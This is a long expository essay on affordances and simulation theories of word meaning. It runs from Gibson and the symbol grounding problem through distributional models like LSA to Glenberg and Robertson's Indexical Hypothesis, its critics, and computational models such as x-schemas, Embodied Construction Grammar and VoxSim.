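# Affordances and the simulation theory of word meaning

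## What affordances are and why words might need them

An affordance is an action that an object or situation makes possible for an agent with a given body and abilities. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun from the verb "to afford" in a 1966 book on the senses, according to the Wikipedia article *Affordance* (2020), and developed the idea in a 1977 essay and a 1979 book. Gibson studied vision, but about two decades later some psychologists of language adopted his idea and proposed that people understand a sentence partly by working out what a body could do with the things it names. On this view, readers run a simulation, a partial re-enactment of seeing and acting without the real event. The proposal offered an answer to the old puzzle of how words come to mean anything, and it competed with the view that a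 word's meaning lies in which other words it appears with in text.

### Gibson's definition

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book, defines the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. One of his examples is a seat. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. If the surface is also at knee height, a person can sit on it, whether it is a stool, a bench or a rock ledge. Its colour and texture make no difference. Whether it is large enough, rigid enough or knee-high depends on the body of the animal using it. A seat 45 centimetres off the floor is knee-high for most adults but not for a toddler, and a kitchen chair that is rigid enough for a person is not rigid enough for an elephant.

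So "the chair affords sitting" is incomplete until we know for whom, much as "the station is near" is incomplete until we know what it is near to. The elephant example comes from Glenberg and Robertson (2000), who applied affordances to the meaning of sentences in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*. They add that a chair affords protection against snarling dogs to an adult who can lift it, but not to a small child.

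An affordance does not appear or disappear as people's wishes change. Gibson made this point against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who held that a postbox invites the posting of letters only while the observer has a letter to post. Gibson argued that the postbox always affords letter-mailing to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, and that having a letter to post only makes the box more attractive. The example is awkward for anyone who hopes to find affordances in surfaces alone, because this affordance depends on a postal service as well as on a box with a slot.

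People also get affordances wrong. An adult may mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it. In a well-known experiment, many crawling babies patted a sheet of glass that extended over a drop but would not crawl onto it, though it would have held them. Gibson still thought that the light reaching the eye usually carries enough information for people to perceive basic affordances directly, without inference. Glenberg and Robertson do not commit to this view, and they allow that people learn to detect new affordances.

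Gibson explained affordances more by example than by definition, and he wrote that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like". Psychologists in his tradition still argue about what affordances are, as the blog commentary *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges. Michael Turvey and colleagues proposed in 1981 that an affordance is a disposition of the object, as fragility is a disposition of glass. A stair is climbable, and climbing can happen when an animal with the matching ability is present. Another blog post, *initial thoughts on affordances* (2025), contrasts two later positions. Thomas Stoffregen treats affordances as properties of the system formed by an animal and its environment, while Anthony Chemero denies that they are properties and calls them relations within that system. The choice among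 these accounts matters little for the study of word meaning, because on each of them a complete physical description of a chair still does not determine who can sit on it.

### The traveller with only a dictionary

Language researchers had their own reason to be interested in affordances, a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in a 1990 paper. In Glenberg and Robertson's version, a traveller lands in a foreign country without speaking the language and sees a printed sign at the airport. The traveller has only a dictionary in that same language. It defines the first word on the sign using other unknown words, whose entries contain more unknown words, and so on. However long the traveller keeps looking up words, they learn only how the words relate to one another, not what any of them means.

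In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad considered trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. An adult learning it as a second language would find this difficult but might conceivably succeed, as decipherers of ancient scripts do, by using a first language and knowledge of the world. Learning a first language this way would be impossible because the learner would have nothing to draw on. Harnad thought a purely symbolic model of the mind, which manipulates symbols by rules that refer only to their shapes, is in the same position as the first-language learner. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows such rules well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker but understands nothing of the exchange.

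Grounding connects a word or symbol to perception, action or the world, and not only to other symbols. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, illustrates this by asking his university students what "red" means, a question that stumps them. They say that red is a colour, or they mention wavelengths. A small child who could give neither answer can easily pick out the red things.

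Harnad thought that proposals to simply connect symbols to the things they stand for badly underrate the job, because picking out the right objects and events is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain. Glenberg and Robertson add an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. One set of equations can describe many different physical systems, and one network of relations among symbols likewise fits many different collections of things, so the network alone cannot determine which things the symbols are about.

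### Meaning from word counts

Other researchers think the traveller could get a good deal further than this. In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. This is the distributional hypothesis, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, explain it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who meets ongchoi sautéed with garlic, served over rice and dressed with salty sauces, and who has met spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. The guess is right. (The reader, of course, may well have eaten spinach.)

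A distributional model uses arithmetic instead of the guess. Jurafsky and Martin give counts of how often certain words occur near others in Wikipedia, and three words with two neighbours are enough to show the method.

| Word | Times near "computer" | Times near "pie" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 60 |
| digital | 1,670 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can draw as an arrow: "cherry" goes 2 units across and 442 up. The simplest comparison of two arrows multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, which gives the dot product. For "cherry" and "digital" it is 2 × 1,670 + 442 × 5 = 5,550. Taken alone, that number misleads, because common words have long arrows. The dot product of "strawberry" with itself is only 60 × 60 = 3,600, so by this measure "strawberry" would resemble itself less than "cherry" resembles "digital". Dividing by the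 lengths of both arrows removes the distortion and leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

The arrow for "cherry" has length √(2² + 442²), or about 442, and the one for "digital" about 1,670. Their cosine is 5,550 / (442 × 1,670), or about 0.008, so the arrows are almost at right angles. For "cherry" and "strawberry" the cosine is (2 × 0 + 442 × 60) / (442 × 60), or about 1.00, so the arrows point in almost the same direction, although one is seven times as long as the other. Real models use thousands of neighbours instead of two, but the formula is the same.

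Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) was one of the two distributional models that Glenberg and Robertson set out to test. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, presented it as a possible account of how people learn far more words than anyone teaches them. LSA starts with a table that has a row for every word and a column for every passage; one version used the openings of 30,473 encyclopedia articles. Each cell holds how often the word occurs in the passage. LSA takes the logarithm of each count and divides it by the word's entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is high for words that are spread evenly over many passages, so those words get little weight.

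LSA then uses a technique called singular value decomposition to split the table X into three, X = W S Pᵀ. W places the words on a new set of axes, P places the passages on the same axes, and S holds a number for each axis that reflects how much of the table it accounts for. LSA keeps the 300 or so most important axes and drops the rest. As a result, words that never occur together can end up close to each other. Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) show this in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* with the titles of nine technical memos, five on human-computer interaction and four on the mathematics of graphs. "Human" and "user" never share a title, and the correlation between their rows is −0.38, but both appear with "computer", "interface" and "system". With only two axes kept, the correlation rises to 0.94, while the one between "human" and the graph-theory term "minors" falls from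 −0.29 to −0.83.

This works better than one might expect. LSA did about as well at picking out synonyms in a test of English as a foreign language as the non-native speakers who took it. It represents a whole sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Landauer and colleagues admitted that LSA ignores word order and that a picture of reality drawn from text alone "is bound to be somewhat sterile and bloodless", but they argued that writers put so much of what they see and feel into words that a model can learn much of it from text. That argument has held up well. Word vectors are now central to large language models, where they change with the surrounding words. This answers the complaint about word order, but the complaint about grounding still applies, at least to models that learn only from text.

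Landauer and Dumais thought this could be fixed too, by adding columns for pictures and marking the ones that show rabbits, so that LSA would learn which scenes go with "rabbit". Glenberg and Robertson objected that somebody must first tell the program which pictures contain rabbits, which is the very problem it was supposed to solve. This objection is weaker now that programs can recognise rabbits in pictures.

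Glenberg and Robertson's other objection does not depend on the state of image recognition. A cosine measures how similar two patterns of use are, not whether an action is possible. People can tell at once that a newspaper could shield their face from the wind and a matchbook could not, even if they have never read of anyone trying. The answer depends on the size of the object and the size of a face. If understanding a sentence includes knowing such things, then a reader needs something like affordances, and they doubted that word counts could supply them.

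### Meaning as re-enactment

The alternative they favoured dates back to at least 1874, when the neurologist Carl Wernicke wrote that the concept of the word "bell" consists of associated memory images of how bells look, feel and sound. He later located those images in the parts of the cortex that serve the corresponding senses. Bergen, in *Embodiment, simulation and meaning*, sees this as an outline of the whole simulation idea, that understanding "bell" means reactivating some of what the brain does when a bell is there. Davis and Yee (2021), in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, trace the idea further back, to John Locke and David Hume, who built concepts out of sensory experience. It lost ground from the 1950s, when many researchers came to think of the mind as a computer working on abstract symbols, and returned in the 1990s, largely because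 of the grounding problem. If thinking reuses the brain's systems for perception and action, the gap between symbols and the world is smaller. In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed this idea in his account of perceptual symbols, stored representations that keep some of the structure of the perceptions they came from. Linguists who study meaning as a product of bodily experience arrived at similar views. So did robot builders, from whom the name "simulation semantics" comes, when they saw that the routines a machine needs to carry out a command might also serve for understanding it. According to Bergen, none of these schools holds that simulation is necessary or sufficient for all understanding.

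Glenberg and Robertson proposed, in their Indexical Hypothesis, that readers build the meaning of a sentence from affordances, or what the things in it allow a body to do. Whether they were right depends first on whether readers use affordances to understand the sentence, or understand it some other way and imagine the action afterwards. Critics of the simulation view hold the second position, and activity in the brain's motor areas while someone reads "kick" is consistent with both. A separate question is whether a program can learn affordances at all, from text, from images or by acting on things and observing the results. A program might learn from text alone that elephants do not sit on kitchen chairs, even if people work it out by imagining the elephant and the chair.

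## How the theory builds a sentence's meaning from affordances

The Indexical Hypothesis grew out of a wider theory about memory. In *What memory is for*, Glenberg (1997) argued that memory evolved to help animals act in a dangerous world, and that the meaning of an object, an event or a sentence for a person is what that person can do with it. For example, part of the meaning of the cup on his desk is how far he must reach for it, how his fingers fit the handle and how hard he has to lift, all of which he can judge by looking. The rest comes from memory. He has poured coffee into this cup and drunk from it, and that makes it his cup, though he can't see who owns it by looking.

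In Glenberg and Robertson's 2000 restatement of the theory, the actions available to a person depend on affordances, learning history and goals. A chair in a museum affords sitting just as any other chair does, but visitors have learned not to sit on it. At home, a person will sit on a chair to rest or stand on it to change a light bulb.

Glenberg calls combining these influences "meshing" and compares it to pronouncing "dog". The tongue prepares for the vowel while it makes the "d", because the same tongue has to make both sounds. Ideas constrain each other in a similar way. If you imagine a ball, add yellow and white stripes, and then let the air out, the stripes crumple along with the ball, although nobody told you they would.

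On this theory, language changes which actions are open to the listener. Suppose your wine glass is empty at dinner and your companion says "Here, take mine." Your companion's glass was already within reach, but now you may drink from it. If your companion says "Don't touch it" while you are looking past the glass at the salt, you will be puzzled, because the remark does not fit anything you were about to do. Glenberg also considers a beautiful sunset, which seems meaningful although nobody can do anything with it. He answers that it suggests actions that go with warmth, relaxation and a good beer, but this stretches the idea of action rather far.

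### From phrases to a scene

Glenberg and Robertson apply this to the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb." In the first step, which they call indexing, the reader links "Jareb", "the chair" and "the light bulb" to particular things. These may be real things in the room or, more often, stored representations of such things.

Next the reader derives affordances from the things the words refer to, not from the words themselves. This chair's seat is level, low enough for Jareb to step onto, and strong enough to hold him. The bulb affords unscrewing to anyone who can reach it.

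In the third step, the reader meshes these affordances, guided by the syntax. "Stood on" puts Jareb on top of the chair, and "to change" supplies a goal. Standing on the chair serves that goal because it brings his hand up to the bulb. The reader has now combined the affordances into a set of actions that a body could carry out. According to Glenberg and Robertson, the sentence is meaningful to the extent that the reader can do this.

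If Jareb is a pet fish or a baby, the reader still knows who Jareb is and which chair is meant, so the first step works. The second step fails because chairs do not afford standing to fish or babies. If Jareb is an adult and the chair is rickety, the outcome depends on his weight and the chair's condition, and a reader who has that chair in mind should expect trouble. But "Jareb stood on the rickety chair and it collapsed" still makes sense, so meshing has to allow for attempts that fail, as long as the reader can picture the failure.

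A nonsensical sentence can also become sensible without any change in its words. In Glenberg and Robertson's example, a man called Erik dries his feet with his glasses, which makes no sense until we learn that he is clowning around in a huge pair carved out of sponge.

Syntax can also convey an action. *Action-Sentence Compatibility* explains that a verb followed by a recipient and a thing, as in "Anna passed Tom the salt", evokes a general schema of giving. Glenberg uses an example from the linguist Adele Goldberg, "She sneezed the foam off the beer." "Sneeze" does not normally take an object, yet most people understand the sentence at once because they know what a sneeze could do to foam. Readers may also have to infer steps the sentence doesn't mention. *Embodied cognition and L2 sentence comprehension* describes a man who hangs his jacket on the collapsible handle of a suitcase, which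 he can do only after pulling the handle out.

### When the chair is not there

Most sentences are about things that aren't present, so the theory uses Barsalou's perceptual symbols to stand in for them. Unlike the word "chair", a perceptual symbol of a chair keeps some of the chair's structure, and a reader can work out from that structure whether someone could stand on the chair. Perceptual symbols keep only what the person was attending to, which Glenberg thinks is mostly what matters for the actions the person has in mind.

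Casasanto (2022), in *Embodied Semantics*, describes how the brain might simulate a word's meaning. When someone strokes a cat, separate areas of the cortex process how it looks, sounds and feels. Other areas, called convergence zones, combine the results and store a lasting trace. Hearing the word "cat" later runs the process roughly in reverse, and the context determines which parts of it run. "My pet cat is a white Angora" may bring back the feel of soft fur, and "The black cat dashed across the road" may bring back fast movement. This is usually unconscious, so a person who sees no mental image may still be simulating.

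People don't start stroking the air when they read about stroking a cat, and Casasanto thinks it is unclear why not. According to the summary in *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension*, Glenberg and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese had already suggested that the brain blocks the movement but goes on predicting what it would feel like.

Here Glenberg also departs from Gibson's idea of direct perception. No light reaches the eye from a chair in a novel, so the reader has to derive its affordances from memory. Glenberg mostly avoided the word "affordance" in 1997 because he did not want to adopt Gibson's aversion to letting memory add to what the senses provide. The disagreement continues in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, which defends an embodied approach to language but criticises theories that ground meaning in simulations of past experience.

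### Bodies in place of rules

A person who is sitting can eat or swing their legs, but cannot jump. A program that reasons with symbols needs a rule to exclude that combination. Glenberg and Robertson think that people need no such rule, because they combine actions in a medium where impossible combinations cannot form. Glenberg made a similar point about the neural networks of the 1990s, which would learn that a Coke bottle is a chair as readily as they would learn that it is a weapon. Someone who thinks about the bottle's shape and weight will accept that it can be a weapon but not that it can be a chair.

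Not all of these limits come from the body. Glenberg discusses a man who pastes wallpaper on a wall and then puts his mug of coffee on the wallpaper. The problem is gravity, not the man's arms. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* prefers the word "grounded" to "embodied" for this kind of reason, and lists gravity among the things that shape concepts.

Glenberg and Robertson also argue that a system of arbitrary symbols could never do what people do here, however much anyone improved it. They return to the newspaper and the matchbook, and ask how such a system could find out, without being told, which of them can shield a face. They consider four methods:

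- The system could put the symbols for "matchbook" and "face" side by side. But a string of ones and zeros has no width, so nothing follows about whether one thing covers the other.
- It could store the shapes in such detail that it can draw them. Then the drawing does the work, and the code behind it is no longer arbitrary, because it is systematically related to how things look.
- It could deduce the answer from facts. With enough facts it will deduce too much: matchbooks are cardboard, people recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face.
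- It could weigh the facts for and against. But sensible ideas can score badly too. Snapping a pencil ruins the pencil and pushing half of it through a tennis ball ruins the ball, yet the two together make a usable spinner for a board game.

The second method is the weak point of this argument. A program that stored the matchbook as 5 centimetres wide and the face as 15 could get the right answer by subtraction, without a body or a drawing. Glenberg and Robertson would presumably reply that measurements are not arbitrary symbols. That is reasonable, but computers can store measurements as easily as other data, so the argument rules out much less than it seems to.

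### Is simulation the meaning, or only a help?

Casasanto notes that simulations constitute a word's meaning in some versions of the theory and are only part of it in more moderate ones. Weiskopf, in *Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension*, separates three claims about sentences. The strongest is that understanding a sentence is simulating what it describes. A weaker one is that understanding requires simulation and other things too. The weakest is that people can use simulation to understand but do not need it. He counts Glenberg and Robertson among the defenders of the strongest claim, and complains that others shift between the three. If simulation is the meaning, a person who cannot simulate an action cannot understand a sentence about it, but if simulation only helps, that person may understand the sentence more slowly or less vividly.

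Theories of an amodal code offer a rival explanation for any signs of simulation that researchers find. These theories hold that concepts are in a format that belongs to neither the senses nor the motor system. According to *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts*, their defenders, including Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza, argue that a reader first retrieves the amodal concept and that activity then spreads to the sensory and motor areas. On this view, simulation does occur, but only after the reader has understood the concept.

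Weiskopf thinks only the weakest claim survives. He takes one of Glenberg and Robertson's own nonsense sentences, in which Adam pulls a ham sandwich out of his golf bag and uses it to chisel ice off his windscreen. Readers gave it the lowest rating for making sense. Yet any reader can tell that Adam used something to remove the ice, that it had been in the golf bag, and that the sandwich must have been hard. They could hardly tell these things without understanding the sentence.

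He also notes that a man who stands on a corner and a man who waits there may look exactly alike, but only the second must have a purpose. In another of his examples, we learn from "The dax was sleeping on the bed" that a dax is a living creature, without knowing what one looks like or whether it curls up to sleep.

Glenberg can address the first two cases. His theory includes goals, so the man who waits differs from the man who stands in what he is prepared to do next, although this leaves open how a simulation represents a goal such as meeting one's girlfriend. A reader who concludes that the sandwich was hard has started to repair the scene, as with the sponge glasses. The dax is harder to explain, because the reader learns something even though there is no object to link the word to and no perceptual symbol to consult.

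Weiskopf thinks the dispute is about how much "understanding" should include. He requires only that a person know what would make the sentence true. Glenberg and Robertson require more, as an earlier study of theirs shows. They taught people to use a compass and a map. People who heard and read the instructions answered questions about them roughly as well as people who heard them while someone pointed out the parts. The readers were slower than the other group when they used a real compass, but they made no more errors than that group did.

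Weiskopf's cases seem to me too strong for the claim that understanding any sentence just is simulating it.

They do not address the more modest idea that people draw on their bodies when they judge whether a described action would work. His separate argument against that idea relies on the difference between what a person knows and the form in which the person stores it. I can use a photograph, a drawing or a sentence to tell you that the cat is asleep. Similarly, people may know a great deal about what bodies can do without storing that knowledge in the systems that move their own bodies. Anyone who knows that sweaters leak can tell that a sweater full of water would make a bad pillow without imagining lying on it.

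One of Glenberg's critics asked why children with severe motor impairments do not think in strikingly different ways. Glenberg replied that evolution has tuned human perception to what human bodies can do, so such children can detect affordances that they cannot use themselves. This reply protects the theory but makes meaning depend less on the individual's own body. It also brings Glenberg closer to Weiskopf, who thinks that a creature that could hardly move might learn what a chair is by watching people sit.

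### Abstract words, "not" and 943

Abstract words are an obvious difficulty for the theory, since justice isn't an object people can pick up or stand on. *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* points out that amodal theories can handle these words easily, because an amodal code can represent "justice" in the same way as "chair".

Glenberg's answer, which he takes from the linguists George Lakoff and Leonard Talmy, is that people understand abstract situations through concrete ones. Talmy analysed many words in terms of forces. In "John cannot leave the house", John tends towards leaving, but a stronger force, which the sentence does not name, holds him back. In "should not", the opposing force is a value or a belief. Glenberg also cites mistakes that children make after they have used the right words, such as saying "behind the dinner" for "after the dinner", or that their loose teeth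 are "all the same length of loose". Children extend words for space to time and other subjects, but rarely the reverse. This is good evidence that children draw on their understanding of space, but weaker evidence that an adult who says "after dinner" is still thinking of a place.

The analysis of forces suits "cannot" better than plain "not". In "Jareb did not stand on the chair," no force holds Jareb back. A reader who simulates him standing there has to mark the simulation as something that did not happen. That mark is not an affordance of Jareb, the chair or anything else in the scene.

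Numbers are harder still to explain. People can grasp small ones by matching objects one to one, and Glenberg suggests that they usually treat 943 as "a lot". But they can also do sums with it. He explains this as a drilled skill of replacing shapes with other shapes. For example, a person adding 9 and 4 has learned to write 13. He accepts that the numerals are close to meaningless during this process, and thinks this is why so many people find arithmetic boring. Mathematicians, he adds, go beyond the numerals and imagine the quantities. Still, replacing shapes by memorised rules is what Harnad meant by a symbol system. Glenberg's account therefore gives the mind a symbol system, which he defends by saying that most thinking does not work like that.

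### Choosing among affordances

A person can read a newspaper, wear it as a scarf or roll it up to fish a slipper out from under the bed. The list of possible uses is endless, so a reader cannot go through it at every noun. Glenberg replies that people seldom have to choose from all possible actions, because each situation grows out of the one before. For example, work turns into lunch when a colleague comes into someone's office and the two walk to the lift. Bodily states narrow the options further, such as when terror keeps a person from strolling.

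Earlier sentences in a text narrow what readers imagine. If a story has dwelt on the butler's insults, "the cook tripped the butler" will make readers think of revenge, and if it has described the cook raising her leg, they will think of her foot. A reader of "Mary flew from Madrid to New York" need not imagine the metal detector at the airport, but could if the story made it relevant.

Glenberg and Robertson had objected that a system of symbols would produce too many irrelevant deductions. Weiskopf replies that a simulation can also be full of irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the matchbook or the noise of the wind. How a mind finds what is relevant without checking everything is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem, and Weiskopf argues that it arises whatever format the mind uses. He is right that neither side had a solution, and this greatly weakens the objection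 about deduction. Glenberg and Robertson themselves said they had yet to explain how readers derive affordances and how meshing works. Later researchers tried to answer some of these questions with mathematics.

For many objects, people can tell what a thing affords without first knowing what it is. This counters another worry about the theory, that knowing what a thing is must come first. A tired walker can see that a rock ledge would do as a seat without having a name for the ledge. Glenberg describes a baby whose idea of a table grows out of what she can do with it. At first the table is just the place where meals happen, then something to pull herself up on, then something to bang, and later a surface to draw on.

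The worry is more serious for Gibson's postbox, because nobody could guess its use from its shape. It is also more serious for words, because the sound of "table" doesn't indicate what tables afford. The listener must first connect the word to the right object or perceptual symbol. In 1997 Glenberg called this a deep problem and said he would not address it there.

### Mixed codes and symbol ungrounding

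Many of these difficulties apply only to the view that all meaning is simulation. Hybrid theories combine simulation with a more abstract code. According to *Sound-Action Symbolism*, they include "semantic hubs" that combine contributions from the separate sensory and motor systems, and growing evidence supports them. Casasanto's convergence zones are a step in this direction, since the lasting trace of a cat is in areas that serve no single sense. Harnad also wanted to connect symbols to perception rather than abolish them.

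Some of the evidence comes from patients. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* describes people with damage to the left temporal lobe who can no longer recognise either living things or non-living objects, depending on the patient, whichever sense they use. One would expect this if the damage affected a store of knowledge that all the senses share.

The choice is also less stark than the words "modal" and "amodal" suggest. *Modal and amodal cognition* distinguishes two scales: how far a representation preserves the structure of the thing, and whether it belongs to one sense or to all of them. A mental map that a person could build equally well by sight or by touch would preserve structure without belonging to either sense. Such a map might be all a reader needs to compare a matchbook with a face.

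A hybrid theory can use the abstract code to explain how people understand sums, plain negation and the dax, and simulation to explain how they understand newspapers and matchbooks. But the theory will fit any result unless its supporters specify in advance when people use each code.

In 2018, Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues proposed how a child might come to have both, reversing Harnad's puzzle with the idea of "symbol ungrounding". As McGregor and Lim (2018) summarise it in *Affordances in Grounded Language Learning*, a child's first words are bound up with the situations in which adults use them and with what the child can do there, rather than being empty symbols that the child must then attach to things. "Cup" might begin as part of reaching, holding and drinking with a parent. Words gradually separate from these situations and become symbols that people can use anywhere. If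 this is right, abstract words fit the theory as cases in which this separation has gone a long way.

McGregor and Lim took a first step towards a computer model of this process, but they used sentences from Wikipedia instead of a child's encounters with objects. They acknowledge that they had in effect mapped one statistical representation of a body of text onto another, so their model cannot show whether children's words start out tied to affordances.

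## Formal models of meaning as simulation

Glenberg and Robertson described in words how a reader turns affordances into a scene. A program that does the same needs a much more detailed account of what an action consists of, how grammar selects one, and which properties of a cup determine whether a spoon will fit in it. Several groups have worked out enough of this detail to run at least part of the process on a computer.

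### Actions as networks

In *Talking the Talk is Like Walking the Walk*, Narayanan (1997) set out to explain how "Jack is walking to the store" differs in meaning from "Jack has walked to the store". He started from what a robot would need to walk, and represented each action as an executing schema, or x-schema, a small control network that tracks conditions, resources and progress.

An x-schema is a kind of Petri net, a diagram that computer scientists use for processes in which several things happen at once. It consists of places, which stand for conditions or supplies, and transitions, which stand for events. Tokens sit in the places, and their arrangement at any moment is the state of the action. Whether a transition can fire depends on the places that lead into it:

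- An enabling place, such as "the ground is steady", must hold a token, which stays there afterwards.
- An inhibitory place, such as "the ground is slippery", must be empty.
- A resource place, such as energy, must hold at least as many tokens as the event costs.

Firing takes the cost out of each resource place and adds tokens to the places that the transition leads to. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, and w is the cost or yield of the event, then

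M(p) becomes M(p) − w for a resource, and M(p) + w for an outcome.

Suppose Jack has five tokens of energy and each step uses one. After three steps he has two left. If the ground then turns slippery, he cannot take a fourth step, even though he has enough energy. Parameters such as his speed and destination change how the walk goes without changing the network.

When the "step" transition sends a command to a motor, the network controls a real walk. When it sends no command, the network literally simulates a walk. The tokens move in the same way, and a program can read the consequences from where they end up.

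Narayanan adds a general controller, itself an x-schema, with the stages that most actions share: getting ready, starting, being under way, finishing and having a result. It also has branches for repeating, suspending and interrupting. Grammar determines where the first token goes. "Has walked to the store" puts the token at the result, so Jack is at the store and perhaps a little tired. "Is walking to the store" puts it in the middle, so he is not there yet and is using energy. Some verbs affect the controller directly. "Stumble" signals that a walk is interrupted, and "cough" favours repetition, which is why "he is coughing" usually means more than one cough.

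The model also explains why "Jack was walking" implies that Jack walked, while "Jack was walking to the store" doesn't imply that he walked to the store, since a bus may have hit him on the way. Logicians had explained the difference using sets of predictable futures. In Narayanan's network, walking yields its result after every two steps, but walking to the store yields its result only if a token reaches the place "at the store".

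Simulation semantics, which Bergen traces to a 2004 paper by Jerome Feldman and Narayanan, holds that people understand language about an action with the control systems they use to perform it. Words need to set only a few of the controls, as Bergen and Chang illustrate in *Embodied Construction Grammar* with a network for jumping. The network represents what a jump requires, which is a firm surface and enough energy, and its stages, in which the legs coil and then extend, leaving the jumper in the air. The same network covers cats and people, and a sentence only has to supply details such as who jumps, when and in which direction.

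On a computer without a body, "energy" seems to be only a counter with an English label, so Harnad's objection to symbols would apply to x-schemas too. The advantage of x-schemas over a list of facts is that running them produces consequences in the right order and uses up resources.

### From a sentence to a simulation

Embodied Construction Grammar (ECG) connects sentences to these networks. Its basic unit is the construction, a pairing of a form with a meaning. Words and sentence patterns are both constructions. The meaning is usually a schema, a short list of roles to fill. The schema for tossing has roles for a tosser and a thing tossed, and it specifies that the force is low and the thing flies.

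Bergen and Chang, in *Embodied Construction Grammar in Simulation-Based Language Understanding*, trace the sentence "Mary tossed me a drink" through the whole process. Each part of it contributes something:

| Form | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Mary" | a known individual |
| "tossed" | the tossing schema, at a time in the past |
| "me" | the speaker |
| "a drink" | one drink, new to the conversation |
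| the order giver, verb, recipient, thing | a transfer, in which one person's action causes another to receive something |

No word in "Mary tossed me a drink" means "give". The word order supplies that idea, which must then be combined with the meaning of "toss". The two fit together because both involve someone exerting force on a thing, so tossing becomes the means of the transfer and Mary becomes both tosser and giver. "Mary slept me a drink" fails because sleeping exerts no force on anything. "Mary tossed the floor a drink" is odd because a floor cannot receive things in the required sense.

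The analysis produces what Bergen and Chang call a semantic specification, a set of parameters for the simulation:

agent = Mary; recipient = the speaker; thing = a drink; means = toss; force = low; time = past

The x-schema for tossing then runs with these settings. At the start, the drink is within Mary's reach and the speaker does not have it. Mary then has it in her hand and launches it towards the speaker, using a little energy. The drink leaves her hand, travels through the air and ends up with the speaker. Hardly any of this is explicit in the sentence. With "Mary is about to toss me a drink", the token stops at the ready stage, so the drink is still in her hand.

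As published, the network would simulate tossing an open glass of wine just as it simulates tossing a can. It checks that the drink is in Mary's hand, but not that the drink can be tossed without spilling. A reader who derived the affordances of a full wine glass would expect the wine to spill. The x-schema can include such a condition, but only if a modeler thinks to add it.

ECG also handles metaphor, as in "Mary tossed *The Enquirer* a juicy tidbit", where the recipient is a newspaper. A stored mapping links handing over objects to passing on information and carries inferences from one to the other, so the low force of a toss becomes a casual manner of speaking.

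Because the analysis comes before the simulation, a reader can work out who did what even when the scene is impossible. In *Simulated Action in an Embodied Construction Grammar*, Bergen, Chang and Narayan point out that people understand "My pet chicken kissed me on the cheek", although chickens have no lips. Separating analysis from simulation would also explain how Weiskopf's readers can follow the story of the man who chisels ice with a ham sandwich. But it also means that part of understanding is not simulation. Bergen and colleagues reply that schemas are not amodal symbols, because each summarises a pattern in perception or action. In the programs, however, a schema is a list of named roles, and its connection to perception exists mainly in the theory.

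### What a cup is for

ECG covers verbs in much more detail than objects. VoxML, a modelling language by James Pustejovsky and Nikhil Krishnaswamy, adds the missing detail about objects. A VoxML entry links a word such as "cup" to a three-dimensional shape and to facts about how that shape behaves. Their program VoxSim uses these entries to turn sentences into animations in a game engine, the software that draws video games and calculates their physics.

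*Multimodal Semantic Simulations of Linguistically Underspecified Motion Events* (Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2016) explains that each entry gives the object a habitat, the conditions under which it normally exists. For example, a pencil lies flat rather than balancing on its tip, and a cup stands with its opening upwards. The entry also lists two kinds of affordance. Gibsonian affordances come from the object's shape (a person can grasp a cup), and telic affordances come from its purpose (a cup is for drinking from). Gibson's postbox would need a telic affordance for posting letters.

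VoxSim represents verbs as short programs. "Put" has three steps: grasp the object, move it while holding it, and let go when it reaches the destination. The destination depends on the other object, so "on the table" means the top surface and "on the wall" means a vertical one. If a user asks VoxSim to put a knife on a cup, it lays the knife across the rim. To put the knife in the cup, VoxSim has to turn it first, because a knife lying flat will not fit.

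Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations*, apply the same reasoning to a spoon and a mug. The mug is hollow and symmetrical about its vertical axis, so its opening must lie along that axis, and its habitat indicates that the opening faces up. VoxSim compares the spoon's dimensions with the opening and finds that the spoon fits only on end, without needing a rule written for spoons and mugs. Glenberg and Robertson thought no system of arbitrary symbols could make this kind of inference about matchbooks and faces, but VoxSim makes it using stored measurements.

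Animating a sentence requires details that the sentence may leave out. "Slide the block across the table" does not specify a speed, but a game engine has to move the block at a particular one, so VoxSim picks such values at random. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy then had people choose the best of three animations for a description, and the best of three descriptions for an animation, which gave them data on what a typical slide looks like. Human readers may never settle on a speed. ECG can leave out such details by treating an event as a single unit, and is probably closer to what readers do in that respect.

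### Roy's robot

VoxSim's cups exist only in a virtual world, which would not satisfy the roboticist Deb Roy. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) sets two conditions for a belief about a cup to count as grounded. The cup must have caused the belief, for example through light or touch, and the belief must predict what would happen if the agent acted on the cup. Roy deliberately excludes agents that live only in virtual worlds. Beliefs that an agent has only from hearsay are not directly grounded either, but Roy requires only that some of an agent's beliefs meet the standard, so that the others can build on them.

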